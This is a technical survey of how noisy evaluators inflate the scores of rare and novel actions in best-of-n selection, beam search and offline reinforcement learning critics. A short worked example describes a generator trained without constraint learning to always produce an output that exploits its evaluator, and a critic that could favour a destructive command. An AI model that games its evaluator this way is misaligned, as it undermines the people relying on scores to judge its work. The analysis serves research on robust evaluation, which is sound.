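In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that ordinary noise can make selection harmful once there are enough candidates. They studied *beam search*, which keeps the $k$ best partial solutions at each step and extends each in $k$ ways, giving $n = k^2$ candidates for the next selection.

Their model assumes that exactly one candidate is right and the other $n-1$ are wrong. The right one is better by a quality gap $D$, and all scores have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation $s$. The highest score among the wrong candidates exceeds their true value by about $s\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ on average. The right candidate is a single draw and gets no such bonus. Setting the bonus equal to $D$ gives the threshold

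$$n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

Dalal and colleagues expect search to make results worse beyond this number of candidates. The threshold is 2.6 candidates when the gap equals the noise and 16 when the gap is 2.33 times the noise. They call the threshold conservative because, in practice, several candidates may be right and beam search keeps more than one.

The test used MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, so predictable text scores well. The other was a trained process reward model. The table compares the share of correct answers without selection ($k=1$) and with the widest beam ($k=4$), followed by standard errors.

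| Model | Perplexity, $k=1$ | Perplexity, $k=4$ | Reward model, $k=1$ | Reward model, $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.4 ± 1.5 | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |
| Llama | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 54.3 ± 3.4 | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 38.5 ± 2.7 | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |

With perplexity, Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral lost 3.9 at the widest beam. With the reward model, the three models gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points. The better scorer clearly produced better results, but the theory doesn't explain the losses.

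Under the paper's own assumptions, selection always beats a random pick. If $D$ were zero, all $n$ candidates would have the same score distribution, and by symmetry the right one would come first with probability $1/n$. Adding $D>0$ to its score can only help it. Its chance of having the highest score is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x)\,\Phi\!\left(x+\tfrac{D}{s}\right)^{n-1} dx \;>\; \frac{1}{n}.$$

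The threshold is an estimate of the pool size at which the best wrong score equals, on average, the right candidate's score. It is too low for small pools, where the approximation $s\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ overstates the bonus. Even when the two scores are equal on average, choosing the highest score finds the right candidate more often than picking at random. If the gap equals the noise, a pool of three already exceeds the threshold of 2.6, yet the right candidate wins about 63% of the time, against 33% for a random pick.

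In this model, the right candidate is less likely to be chosen as $n$ grows, but only because every added candidate is wrong. A real generator that is right one time in eight will be right about twice in sixteen attempts. The next table compares the two assumptions when the gap equals the noise, which puts both $n = 8$ and $n = 16$ well past the threshold.

| Chance that the chosen candidate is right | $n=2$ | $n=8$ | $n=16$ |
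|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one right candidate, random pick | 50% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Exactly one right candidate, highest score | 76% | 39% | 26% |
| Each candidate right with chance 1/8, random pick | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Each candidate right with chance 1/8, highest score | 18% | 32% | 40% |

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) confirm the pattern in the last row in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same variance, and right answers score higher on average, the chance of choosing a right answer tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

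The losses with perplexity therefore need another explanation. They may be due to chance. If the two results for each model are independent, Llama's loss is about 1.5 standard errors and Mistral's about 1.2, although a comparison within each subject might be more precise. Alternatively, selecting by perplexity may favor worse steps, since a predictable continuation may repeat earlier text or state a common misconception fluently. In that case $D$ is negative, and selection does harm from the second candidate on. If a right candidate outscores a wrong one with probability $q$, adding a second candidate changes the chance of being right by $p(1-p)(2q-1)$, which is negative whenever $q$ is below one half. Dalal and colleagues don't report $q$ for their steps, though knowing it would help to settle the question.

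They also found that in 25 cases where the single sample was right and the widest beam wrong, the beam's answer had the higher score. However, a search for high scores will usually find them, whether its answer is right or wrong. In 44% of the selections they examined in one subject, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart. The scorer barely distinguishes such candidates, which would explain why choosing by score doesn't help, but not why it makes results worse.

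Dalal and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected bonus from the top score. When all candidates have equal noise, this corrects the inflated estimate but gives no reason to choose a different candidate.

Unequal noise can produce a real decline. Yano and colleagues consider right answers with a higher average score and wrong answers with more widely spread scores. With few candidates the higher average decides and selection helps. With many, the wider spread decides and the top score usually belongs to a wrong answer. The balance tips at roughly

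$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2(s_w - s_r)^2}\right),$$

where $s_w$ and $s_r$ are the standard deviations of the scores of wrong and right answers, and $D$ is now the gap between their average scores. The formula resembles the threshold of Dalal and colleagues, but it contains the difference between two noise levels, so with equal noise the tipping point moves to infinity. If the difference is half the gap, $n^*$ is about 7, and if it is a quarter of the gap, about 3,000.

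Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger spread. An answer can be wrong in many ways, and a reward model detects only some of them, so a larger spread seems plausible for agents' wrong commands too.

### Choosing from a generator and training it

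So far the generator has stayed the same while the evaluator chose among its outputs. Developers also use evaluators to train generators, and the same flaw then does more damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
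| Exploits the evaluator | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A random output is worth 0.74 on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of four raises this to 0.84, because the evaluator is usually choosing between good and mediocre outputs. Choosing from eight gives 0.82, because 15% of sets that size contain the exploit, which always gets the highest score. With 19 or more candidates, selection is worse than a random pick. Training the generator to maximise the score without any constraint would make it always produce the exploit, which is worth 0.4.

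Best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of any output by at most $n$, because an output can win only if the generator draws it. With eight candidates, an output with a probability of one in a million wins at most eight times in a million, whereas training can raise its probability to near certainty.

Developers usually restrain training with a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far training has moved the generator's output distribution from the original. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the scores are heavy-tailed. A generator can very rarely produce outputs with enormous scores and otherwise behave normally. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while the divergence is close to zero, even if its outputs are no better than before. The theorem shows that such generators exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

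Best-of-n cannot inflate scores in this way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider scores whose tails fall at least as fast as $\exp(-x^\theta)$, up to scale, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. A smaller $\theta$ allows a heavier tail. The average top score among $n$ outputs then grows no faster than about $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. This bound is $\sqrt{\ln n}$ for $\theta = 2$, which covers normal scores, and $(\ln n)^2$ for $\theta = 1/2$. It limits the score but does not guarantee that the chosen output is good.

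Some training methods use selection to produce their data, and repeating this over several rounds removes the limit that best-of-n has. Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions that the model itself had written. Drawing sixteen solutions per problem gave about three times as many training pairs as drawing two, because more of the hard problems yielded an accepted solution. The model averaged 17.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 21.7% after training on the smaller set, and 20.7% after training on the larger one. The one-point difference between the two sets is small, but the extra pairs brought no visible benefit. Rao and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses among the accepted solutions, which the model learned to imitate.

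## Why rare and novel actions are overrated most

The normal model assumes that the evaluator's errors have the same spread for every action. But its training data may contain thousands of examples of one kind of action and hardly any of another, so its errors can be more spread out for the rarer kind. Actions with more spread-out errors are more likely to get extreme scores, so an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action will pick these actions too often.

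### Rare actions and novel actions

An action is *rare* if the generator seldom proposes it in the current state, and *novel* if it is unlike the actions in the evaluator's training data. An action can be one without being the other.

Suppose a coding agent's generator proposes `git bisect` once in a thousand draws. This command searches a project's history for the change that caused a bug. If the critic learned from recordings of other agents that often used the command, it is rare but not novel, and the critic may score it accurately. Now suppose the developers switch to a newer generator that prefers a package manager released after they trained the critic. The package manager's installation commands are common but novel to the critic.

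This difference affects how easily testing finds the critic's mistakes. A few dozen of the new generator's commands are enough to reveal that the critic misjudges the package manager, but they would probably not include a single `git bisect`, so a mistake about that command could go unnoticed for a long time.

Rarity and novelty overlap when the evaluator learns from the generator's own outputs, because the generator's rare outputs are then also scarce in the training data. Researchers often assume this. For example, *From Curiosity to Caution* uses fresh samples from the generator to approximate a reward model's training data, so its measure of novelty also reflects rarity.

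### Why the widest errors win

The evaluator has to extrapolate where training data is thin, and its errors there are usually larger. Recruiters similarly judge applicants from foreign schools less precisely than those from schools they know. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when recruiters pick the applicants with the highest estimates.

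Consider a familiar action and a novel one whose true values come from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator is unbiased for both, but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar action and 2 for the novel one. It scores the familiar action 1.0 and the novel one 2.0. The agent chooses the novel action, although its expected value given its score is 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the familiar one.

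With one candidate of each kind, neither wins more often over many draws, because both scores are symmetric around 0. The inflation is very different, though. The familiar score has variance 1.25 and the novel score has variance 5, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6.25} = 2.5$. Given that an action with error variance $\sigma^2$ wins, its error averages

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\sigma^2}{2.5}.$$

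That is 0.08 for the familiar action and 1.28 for the novel one, sixteen times as much.

In larger pools, novel actions are also chosen disproportionately often. The table gives results for three pools, with all true values drawn from the same distribution.

| Pool | Novel action wins | Inflation if novel wins | Inflation if familiar wins | True value if novel wins | True value if familiar wins |
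|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 familiar, 1 novel | 50% | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 7 familiar, 1 novel | 26% | 2.14 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| 4 familiar, 4 novel | 74% | 2.31 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1.30 |

A single novel action among eight is chosen 26% of the time, about twice its equal share of 12.5%. Adding it to the seven familiar actions lowers the average true value of the chosen action from 1.21 to 1.09. Adding four novel actions to four familiar ones lowers it from 0.92 to 0.76. The novel actions are just as good on average as the familiar ones, but their scores are so noisy that they displace better actions.

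Emelianov and colleagues proved that when a decision maker selects fewer than half of a large pool of candidates, it over-represents the group with noisier estimates. At exactly half, it selects both groups at the same rate, and above half it under-represents the noisier group. An agent that runs one command out of eight selects far fewer than half. Emelianov and colleagues also proved that taking equal shares from both groups would raise the average quality of the selection. Their proofs assume that both groups are equally good, but an agent's unfamiliar commands may well be worse than its familiar ones.

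Arbuzov describes an extreme case in which ten bidders bid on the same object and one of them knows exactly what it is worth. That bidder wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in five hundred auctions. Likewise, if ten commands are equally good and the evaluator scores one of them exactly, the agent will almost never run that one.

There is also a general ceiling on how much a few wide errors can add. The chosen action's error is at most the largest error in the pool. For $M$ unbiased errors with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, however they are correlated, the expected value of the largest is at most

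$$\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

a result from 1985 that *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) cites. For eight familiar actions this ceiling is 1.32. Replacing one of them with a novel action raises it to 2.24, because the novel action's error variance of 4 makes up 70% of the sum.

### How rare mistakes survive accuracy tests

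The evaluator may make the same large mistake each time it scores a rare action, rather than errors that vary widely. Because the action is rare, this mistake barely affects the evaluator's average accuracy on a test.

Suppose the generator proposes a certain action with probability 0.001, and the evaluator scores it 1 point too high and every other action exactly right. The mean squared error over the generator's outputs is then 0.001, which looks excellent. A test on 1,000 sampled actions would miss the flawed one altogether 37% of the time. However, an agent that draws 1,000 candidates meets it with probability

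$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

With eight candidates, the probability is 0.8%. If the agent makes 21 selections in a run and every state has one such action, it encounters at least one in about 15% of runs. It then takes the action if one extra point is enough to give it the highest score.

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the optimizer chooses an action from the region the model predicts badly. The benefit of a treatment rises linearly with the dose, reaches 1 at a dose of 0.99, and then falls to 0 at the maximum dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited, error-free data on doses spread evenly between 0 and 1, and fits a straight line through the origin. The line's mean squared error is only 0.003. Because the line keeps rising, the analyst recommends the maximum dose and expects a benefit of 0.995, but the actual benefit is 0. Collecting more data wouldn't help, and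 a second analyst who fitted the same kind of line would make the same recommendation.

Something similar happens with language models. In an example from *From Curiosity to Caution*, a reward model scored 1,000 answers to a school mathematics problem. The answer it ranked first was long and wrong, and left out the final-answer line that the prompt required. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for unfamiliarity, that answer fell to 996th place. Across a set of such problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers peaked at 79.3% as the number of candidates grew, then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. The researchers attribute the drop to atypical answers that appear in large samples. Heavy-tailed errors on ordinary-looking answers could also cause such a drop, but the individual example fits the researchers' explanation.

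### Measuring coverage

How far can the evaluator's error on chosen actions exceed its error in tests? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer this with a *coverage coefficient*. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the distribution on which someone measured the evaluator's accuracy, which in their work is the generator's own distribution. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the agent ends up choosing $a$, and let $d(a)$ be the absolute error in its score. The mean squared error and the coverage coefficient are

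$$e^2 = \sum_a p(a)\, d(a)^2, \qquad C = \sum_a \frac{q(a)^2}{p(a)}.$$

To bound the expected error of the chosen action, multiply and divide by $\sqrt{p(a)}$ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\sum_a q(a)\, d(a) = \sum_a \frac{q(a)}{\sqrt{p(a)}} \cdot \sqrt{p(a)}\, d(a) \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_a \frac{q(a)^2}{p(a)}}\;\sqrt{\sum_a p(a)\, d(a)^2} = \sqrt{C\, e^2}.$$

If the agent chooses actions exactly as often as they appear in the test, $C$ is 1 and the bound is the ordinary root mean squared error. $C$ is larger, and coverage is worse, when the agent concentrates its choices on actions that the test seldom includes. If the agent can choose an action that never appears in the test distribution, $C$ is infinite and the test provides no guarantee. The formula therefore also applies to novel actions, if $p$ is the distribution of the data on which the developers originally tested the evaluator.

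In the one-in-a-thousand example, the expected error can equal the bound. If an agent always chose the flawed action, $C$ would be $1/0.001 = 1000$ and the bound would be $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.001} = 1$, which is exactly the error in that action's score. An agent that takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good actions chooses the flawed one whenever it is in the pool. $C$ is then about 400, and the expected error and the bound are both 0.632. With eight candidates the bound is loose: it is 0.032, while the expected error is 0.008.

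The coefficient is easy to calculate for best-of-n if there are no ties. The ratio $q(a)/p(a)$ is then the weight $n u^{n-1}$ that Gui and colleagues use. Averaging its square over the generator's outputs gives

$$C = \int_0^1 n^2 u^{2n-2}\, du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1},$$

or slightly more than $n/2$. With eight candidates, the expected error of the chosen action can be at most 2.1 times the root mean squared error. With a thousand candidates it can be 22 times as large, and the same $\sqrt{n}$ growth appears in the limit that Huang and colleagues prove for the losses from best-of-n.

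This worst case occurs when the errors are concentrated on the top scores. If a thousand equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed errors, the inflation is only 3.24 times the root mean squared error. A real evaluator's multiple may be closer to 3 or to 22, depending on where its errors are, which the mean squared error doesn't measure. Huang and colleagues also define $e^2$ for a single prompt. An average over a whole benchmark is a weaker guarantee, since the evaluator may be much less accurate in the state where the agent is choosing.

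### One evaluator, three sources of candidates

If coverage matters, an evaluator's reliability should depend on where its candidates come from. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that must reach a goal in a maze. The evaluator was a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after a sequence of actions. It scored each plan by the predicted distance from the goal in the network's internal representation, so lower scores were better.

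The experiment used full simulator states saved at 300 moments and compared eight candidate plans from each of three sources. Resetting the simulator allowed every candidate to run from the same state, which is seldom possible with a coding agent.

- **Search:** an optimizer repeatedly adjusted the actions to reduce the predicted distance. Each candidate was the winner of a separate search with 100 starting points and up to 90 steps.
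- **Recordings:** these were action sequences from the training data that had begun in similar states.
- **Proposals:** a generator trained on the recordings wrote plans for the current state and goal.

The network's optimism is the actual distance minus the predicted one.

| Source of candidates | Rank correlation of predicted and actual distance | Best of eight chosen | Actual distance of chosen plan | Mean optimism |
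|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recordings | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the network was useless for ranking the plans from the search, although it ranked recorded and proposed plans fairly well. Its average overestimate was also about nine times as large for the search plans as for the recorded ones. The network was the same in every row, so the differences come from the candidates.

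The mean optimism is averaged over all eight candidates, so it doesn't measure how much the final choice is overestimated. A long search had already selected each search plan for its favourable prediction before the comparison began. Such plans are probably also novel, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of novelty and earlier selection. A second test, over 720 states, shows how the search contributes. The first ten steps of adjustment reduced the actual distance from 25.3 to 23.0. After ninety steps the distance was 23.4, while optimism had risen from 8.6 at the start to 16.7.

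Familiar candidates weren't enough for a good result either. The network was best at ranking the recorded plans, but the ones it chose ended farthest from the goal because Liu and colleagues had matched the recordings to the robot's state, not its goal. The search plans had hugely inflated scores but ended closer to the goal, only slightly farther away than the proposals.

### When the evaluator underrates unfamiliar actions

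A critic could also give a strange command a low score, and there is evidence that neural networks often make cautious predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets with inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The predictions tended to drift towards a constant, close to the best guess possible without the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed terms dominated the output. Some of the networks predicted the reward for each possible choice, much as a critic does. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network. An optimizer that searches for high scores may produce similar inputs.

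If a critic behaves like this, it overrates novel commands only in some states. Suppose 30% of its recorded attempts succeeded, so it scores any novel command at about 0.3. In a promising state where familiar commands score 0.5, a novel command loses even if it is excellent. It wins in a nearly hopeless state where familiar commands score 0.1, although it probably has little chance of success there either. The agent would therefore run novel commands mainly in the states where the critic overrates them.

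Selection has the same effect when an evaluator's errors are balanced. In the pool of four familiar and four novel actions, the novel actions that are selected are overrated by 2.31 on average, and those that are rejected are underrated by 0.53. Arbuzov uses unequal noise to explain why small units, such as small schools in a league table, tend to fill both ends of a ranking. Novel actions also fill both ends, but the agent runs only the action at the top.

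Novel actions that are chosen may still be overrated even when the evaluator is strongly biased against novelty. In the earlier example with one familiar and one novel action, if the evaluator scores novel actions 1 point too low on average, the novel action wins only 34% of the time, but its score when it wins is still 0.71 points too high on average. The evaluator would have to underrate novel actions by about 2.4 points on average, more than twice the standard deviation of their true values, to stop overrating the ones that win. Novel actions would then win only 17% of the time.

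In an example from Bastani and colleagues, half the errors are underestimates, but an optimizer chooses only the overestimated options. An agency assigns refugees to location A or B. Location has no effect on a person's outcome, which is $bx$, where $b$ is positive and $x$ is a personal characteristic that averages zero. Nearly everyone in the records went to B. A regression that penalises large coefficients predicts outcomes at B almost perfectly, but predicts only $bx/2$ at A. It therefore underrates A for people with positive $x$ and overrates it for people with negative $x$. An optimizer that follows the predictions sends the first group to B and the second to A, where their predicted outcomes are too high by $0.4b$ on average. In a more realistic simulation with 43 locations, where no assignment could raise employment, the models still predicted gains of around 60%.

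The objection holds for some evaluators. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores that four reward models gave to thousands of answers to one school mathematics problem. With the best of these models, no wrong answer scored as high as the highest-scoring right ones, so picking the top-scoring answer from a large enough sample would always give a right answer. They note that penalising uncertainty can be too cautious when an evaluator already underestimates. If an evaluator underrates good actions, the agent passes over them, and its logs contain no outcomes that would reveal the mistake, whereas an overrated action that fails leaves a record.

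## Critics trained on recorded data in offline reinforcement learning

In *offline reinforcement learning*, developers train a critic on a fixed set of recordings, and no agent acts during training. If the critic overrates an action that is missing from the recordings, no agent runs the action and records its failure, so nothing in the training reveals the mistake. Many of these critics also learn from their own highest scores, so overestimates from one round of training carry over into the next.

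### Inflation in the training target

The training target in Q-learning, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')$, contains the critic's highest score in the next state $s'$. Training copies the inflation in that score, multiplied by $\gamma$, into the score of the action that led to $s'$. If that action then has the highest score in its own state, the inflation also enters the target for the action before it.

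Suppose that every state offers ten actions and that nothing ever earns a reward, so all true values are 0. At each update, the score of an action becomes its target plus a fresh normal error with standard deviation 1. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Before any updates the scores are pure error, and the highest of the ten averages 1.54. After one update an action's score averages $0.9 \times 1.54 = 1.38$, and after ten updates it averages 9.0. The average $v$ settles where another update leaves it unchanged:

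$$v = 0.9\,(v + 1.54), \qquad v \approx 13.85.$$

The highest score then averages 15.4, ten times the inflation of a single choice. In general, repeated updating multiplies the inflation by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The limit would be the same on average even if the critic made the same ten errors at every update, because the largest of them would enter the target each time.

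The scores of all ten actions rise together in this example, so the choice between them gets no worse. Overestimation does harm when it inflates some states more than others. Suppose one command leads to a state with a single continuation worth 1, and another leads to a state with ten continuations worth 0. With the same errors, one update gives the first command an average score of 0.9, which is correct, and the second an average of 1.38, although its true value is 0.

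### From a simulated robot to Atari games

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced failures of Q-learning to this effect. They assumed errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The largest of $n$ such errors averages

$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1},$$

so when $n$ next actions are equally good, one update overestimates by $\gamma c$ on average.

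They then calculated how much error the method can tolerate. Suppose the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal $L$ steps away. Correct scores rise along the path, from $\gamma^L$ for the first action to $\gamma^{L-1}$ for the second and so on. An overestimate of $\gamma c$ in the first score reverses this order unless

$$\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^{L} \ge \gamma c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma^{L-2}(1-\gamma) \ge c.$$

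The left side of the second inequality is largest at $\gamma = (L-2)/(L-1)$. For a path of 60 steps, that maximum is only 0.0063, so with five actions $\varepsilon$ must stay below 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because a higher one brings neighbouring scores closer together and a lower one pushes distant scores towards zero. This is a worst case, in which every score nearer the goal is already correct.

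Thrun and Schwartz tested the theory on a simulated robot that had to get past an obstacle to a goal. The robot had five possible movements and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. Even with the best of six ways of representing the critic, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One of the less successful networks often overestimated an action's value by 10 or more, although no action could be worth more than 1.

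In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) later showed that overestimation doesn't require random errors. They considered $m$ equally good actions whose scores have errors that sum to zero and have a mean square of $C$. The highest score is then too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, which is a third for ten actions and $C=1$. This minimum occurs when nine scores are slightly too high and the tenth is far too low.

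In one experiment, researchers fitted a polynomial to exact values for each of ten equally good actions, leaving out different states for each action. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. More flexible polynomials matched every sample but were less accurate between samples, so the overestimates grew. A critic trained on exact values can therefore still overestimate at states missing from its data.

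Their main experiment used DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep neural network that learns Atari games from the screen. During training, they averaged the network's highest reward estimates and compared them with the discounted rewards that its best version earned. The estimates were too high in all 49 games. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, they rose enormously while the agent's game results fell. But in *Pong*, the agent played perfectly despite a slight overestimate.

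To test whether the overestimates caused the poor play, van Hasselt and colleagues changed only the training target. In DQN, an older copy of the network picks the next action and scores it. In their version, a form of *double Q-learning*, the current network picked the action and the older copy scored it. On a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for a human tester, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. In their results table, the agent did better in 30 games and worse in 18, with its *Centipede* score falling from 63% to 21%. The worse results may be partly because they kept settings tuned for the original method. The older copy also shares many of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two critics that shared some layers, which reduced overestimation further and gave better results in 47 of 57 games.

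### Learning from a fixed dataset

The Atari agents kept playing while they learned. When the network overestimated the value of an untested move, the agent was likely to try it, and a result worse than predicted lowered the estimate. A critic that learns from a fixed dataset doesn't get this correction, because no new moves are tried during training.

The critic's mistakes also spread to actions that are in the data. Suppose a critic for coding agents learns from recordings in which nobody ran `git reset --hard`, a command that discards uncommitted changes. If the critic happens to score this command highest in some state, the maximum in the training target picks it, and the recorded actions that lead to that state receive inflated scores too. An agent trained to follow the critic may learn to choose such overrated actions, as *SMAC* (2026) points out. According to *RankQ* (2026), the resulting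 updates can make training fail entirely.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the problem *extrapolation error* and described three causes. The dataset may contain nothing similar to the action. It may contain the action only a few times, so that the critic's estimate reflects a lucky outcome rather than the usual one. And training weights each action by how often it appears in the dataset, so the critic may be inaccurate on the actions a new policy chooses most often.

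Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and an algorithm called DDPG. It trains a critic together with a second network, the *actor*, which learns to output the action the critic scores highest. In each experiment, one agent acted and a second learned only from the recordings:

- The first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the second then learned from the whole record.
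- A fully trained agent recorded a million steps of expert behaviour for the second to learn from.
- Both agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm and on the same recordings, but only the first one acted.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or grew out of control. When the two agents trained side by side, the gap was large in every trial.

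The side-by-side experiment is the most informative because the first agent learned well from the same recordings, so poor data cannot explain the second agent's failure. The first agent had an advantage because the recordings contained the results of its own choices. If its critic overrated an action, the agent tried it and the result entered the dataset. The second agent's critic started from different random weights, so it could overrate other actions, which the first agent had no reason to try. Expert recordings didn't help either. The second agent soon learned to take actions the expert never took, and the recordings contained no failures that could correct the critic's high scores for those actions.

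The problem affects agents playing Atari games as well as robots with continuous movements. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), agents trained on recordings from a single policy performed worse than that policy. The algorithms with the best results also had stable value estimates.

### Restricting the maximum to recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed *batch-constrained Q-learning*, which takes the maximum only over actions that the dataset contains for a given state. They proved that in an environment without randomness, a policy's value can always be computed exactly from the data if and only if the policy takes only recorded actions. If the dataset consists of complete runs, the method also does at least as well as the recorded policy from every recorded state. The guarantee fails in a random environment, because an action recorded once with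 a lucky result is still overestimated.

Continuous movements almost never repeat exactly, so the practical version trains a generator to imitate the recorded actions. The generator proposes several actions, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest critic score. This is best-of-n selection inside the training loop. The method reduces to imitating the data with one proposal and no adjustment, and to ordinary Q-learning with unlimited proposals and adjustments. The training target also uses two critics and gives more weight to the lower score.

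Batch-constrained Q-learning matched or beat the agent that had recorded the data in every experiment, and its value estimates stayed stable. Plain imitation did better only on the expert recordings. In an extra test, the recorded expert acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning did much better than this noisy expert, while imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly.

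A generator can still propose an action that the critic has never seen. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed this possibility from training altogether. One simple way to do so is to replace the maximum with the score of the next action in the recording. But the critic then learns only what happens if the agent continues as the recorded agents did. *Implicit Q-learning* instead estimates the value of the better recorded actions by fitting $V(s)$ to minimise

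$$\text{the average of } w\,\big(\hat{Q}(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2,$$

where the weight $w$ is $\tau$ if the action scores above $V(s)$ and $1-\tau$ if it scores below. The result is the $\tau$-*expectile* of the scores. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the highest score among recorded actions.

For example, suppose one in ten recorded actions in a state is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0. The average is 0.1 and the maximum is 1. With $\tau = 0.9$ the expectile is 0.5, because the two sides then balance:

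$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.5.$$

With $\tau = 0.99$ it is 0.92.

A second step fits $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$ with ordinary squared error. Using two steps keeps lucky outcomes from inflating an action's estimated value. An action that succeeds one time in ten is worth 0.1, but an expectile taken directly over its outcomes would be 0.5. The agent then learns by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those that score well.

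This prevents scores for unrecorded actions from entering the target, but an upper expectile of noisy scores is still too high. If the scores are pure normal error with standard deviation 1, their 0.9-expectile is 0.86. If it replaced the maximum in the ten-action example, the scores would settle near 7.8 instead of 13.85. Kostrikov and colleagues counter this overestimation by training two critics and using the lower score.

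Despite these risks, learning from estimates of later steps can help when the recorded data contain few good complete runs. Kostrikov and colleagues compared their method, implicit Q-learning, with a *one-step* method, which learns the value of the recorded behaviour and improves on it once. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. Most AntMaze datasets contain few or no good complete runs, so the learner has to join the start of one run to the end of another. Across six datasets, implicit Q-learning scored a total of 378.0 and the one-step method 125.3. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the scores of unrecorded actions, reached 303.6. On the two datasets from the largest maze, implicit Q-learning scored 39.6 and 47.5, while the one-step method scored 0 on both. On nine walking and running datasets, many of which already contained nearly optimal runs, the totals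 were almost equal, at 692.4 for implicit Q-learning and 684.6 for the one-step method.

### Critics that rank a frozen policy's proposals

Recent systems leave the generator unchanged and train only a critic, which ranks the generator's proposals when the agent acts. *Best-of-Q* (2026) uses implicit Q-learning to train a small network that ranks the actions proposed by a vision-language agent, a model that works from both images and text. It uses this method because training never requires a score for an action missing from the recorded data. The critic must still score such actions when the agent acts, because the generator can propose them.

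Park (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies*, examined this situation with simulated kitchen robots. A frozen policy called π0.5 proposed 16 short sequences of ten movements, a critic scored them, and the robot carried out one before the next round of proposals. Park trained the critic on 5,400 recorded attempts, including the failures. Instead of using a maximum, the training looks for the lowest scores that satisfy two conditions for every recorded sequence:

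$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \ge r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \ge \hat{Q}(s,a).$$

The conditions involve only recorded sequences, so a high score for an unrecorded one cannot enter the training target.

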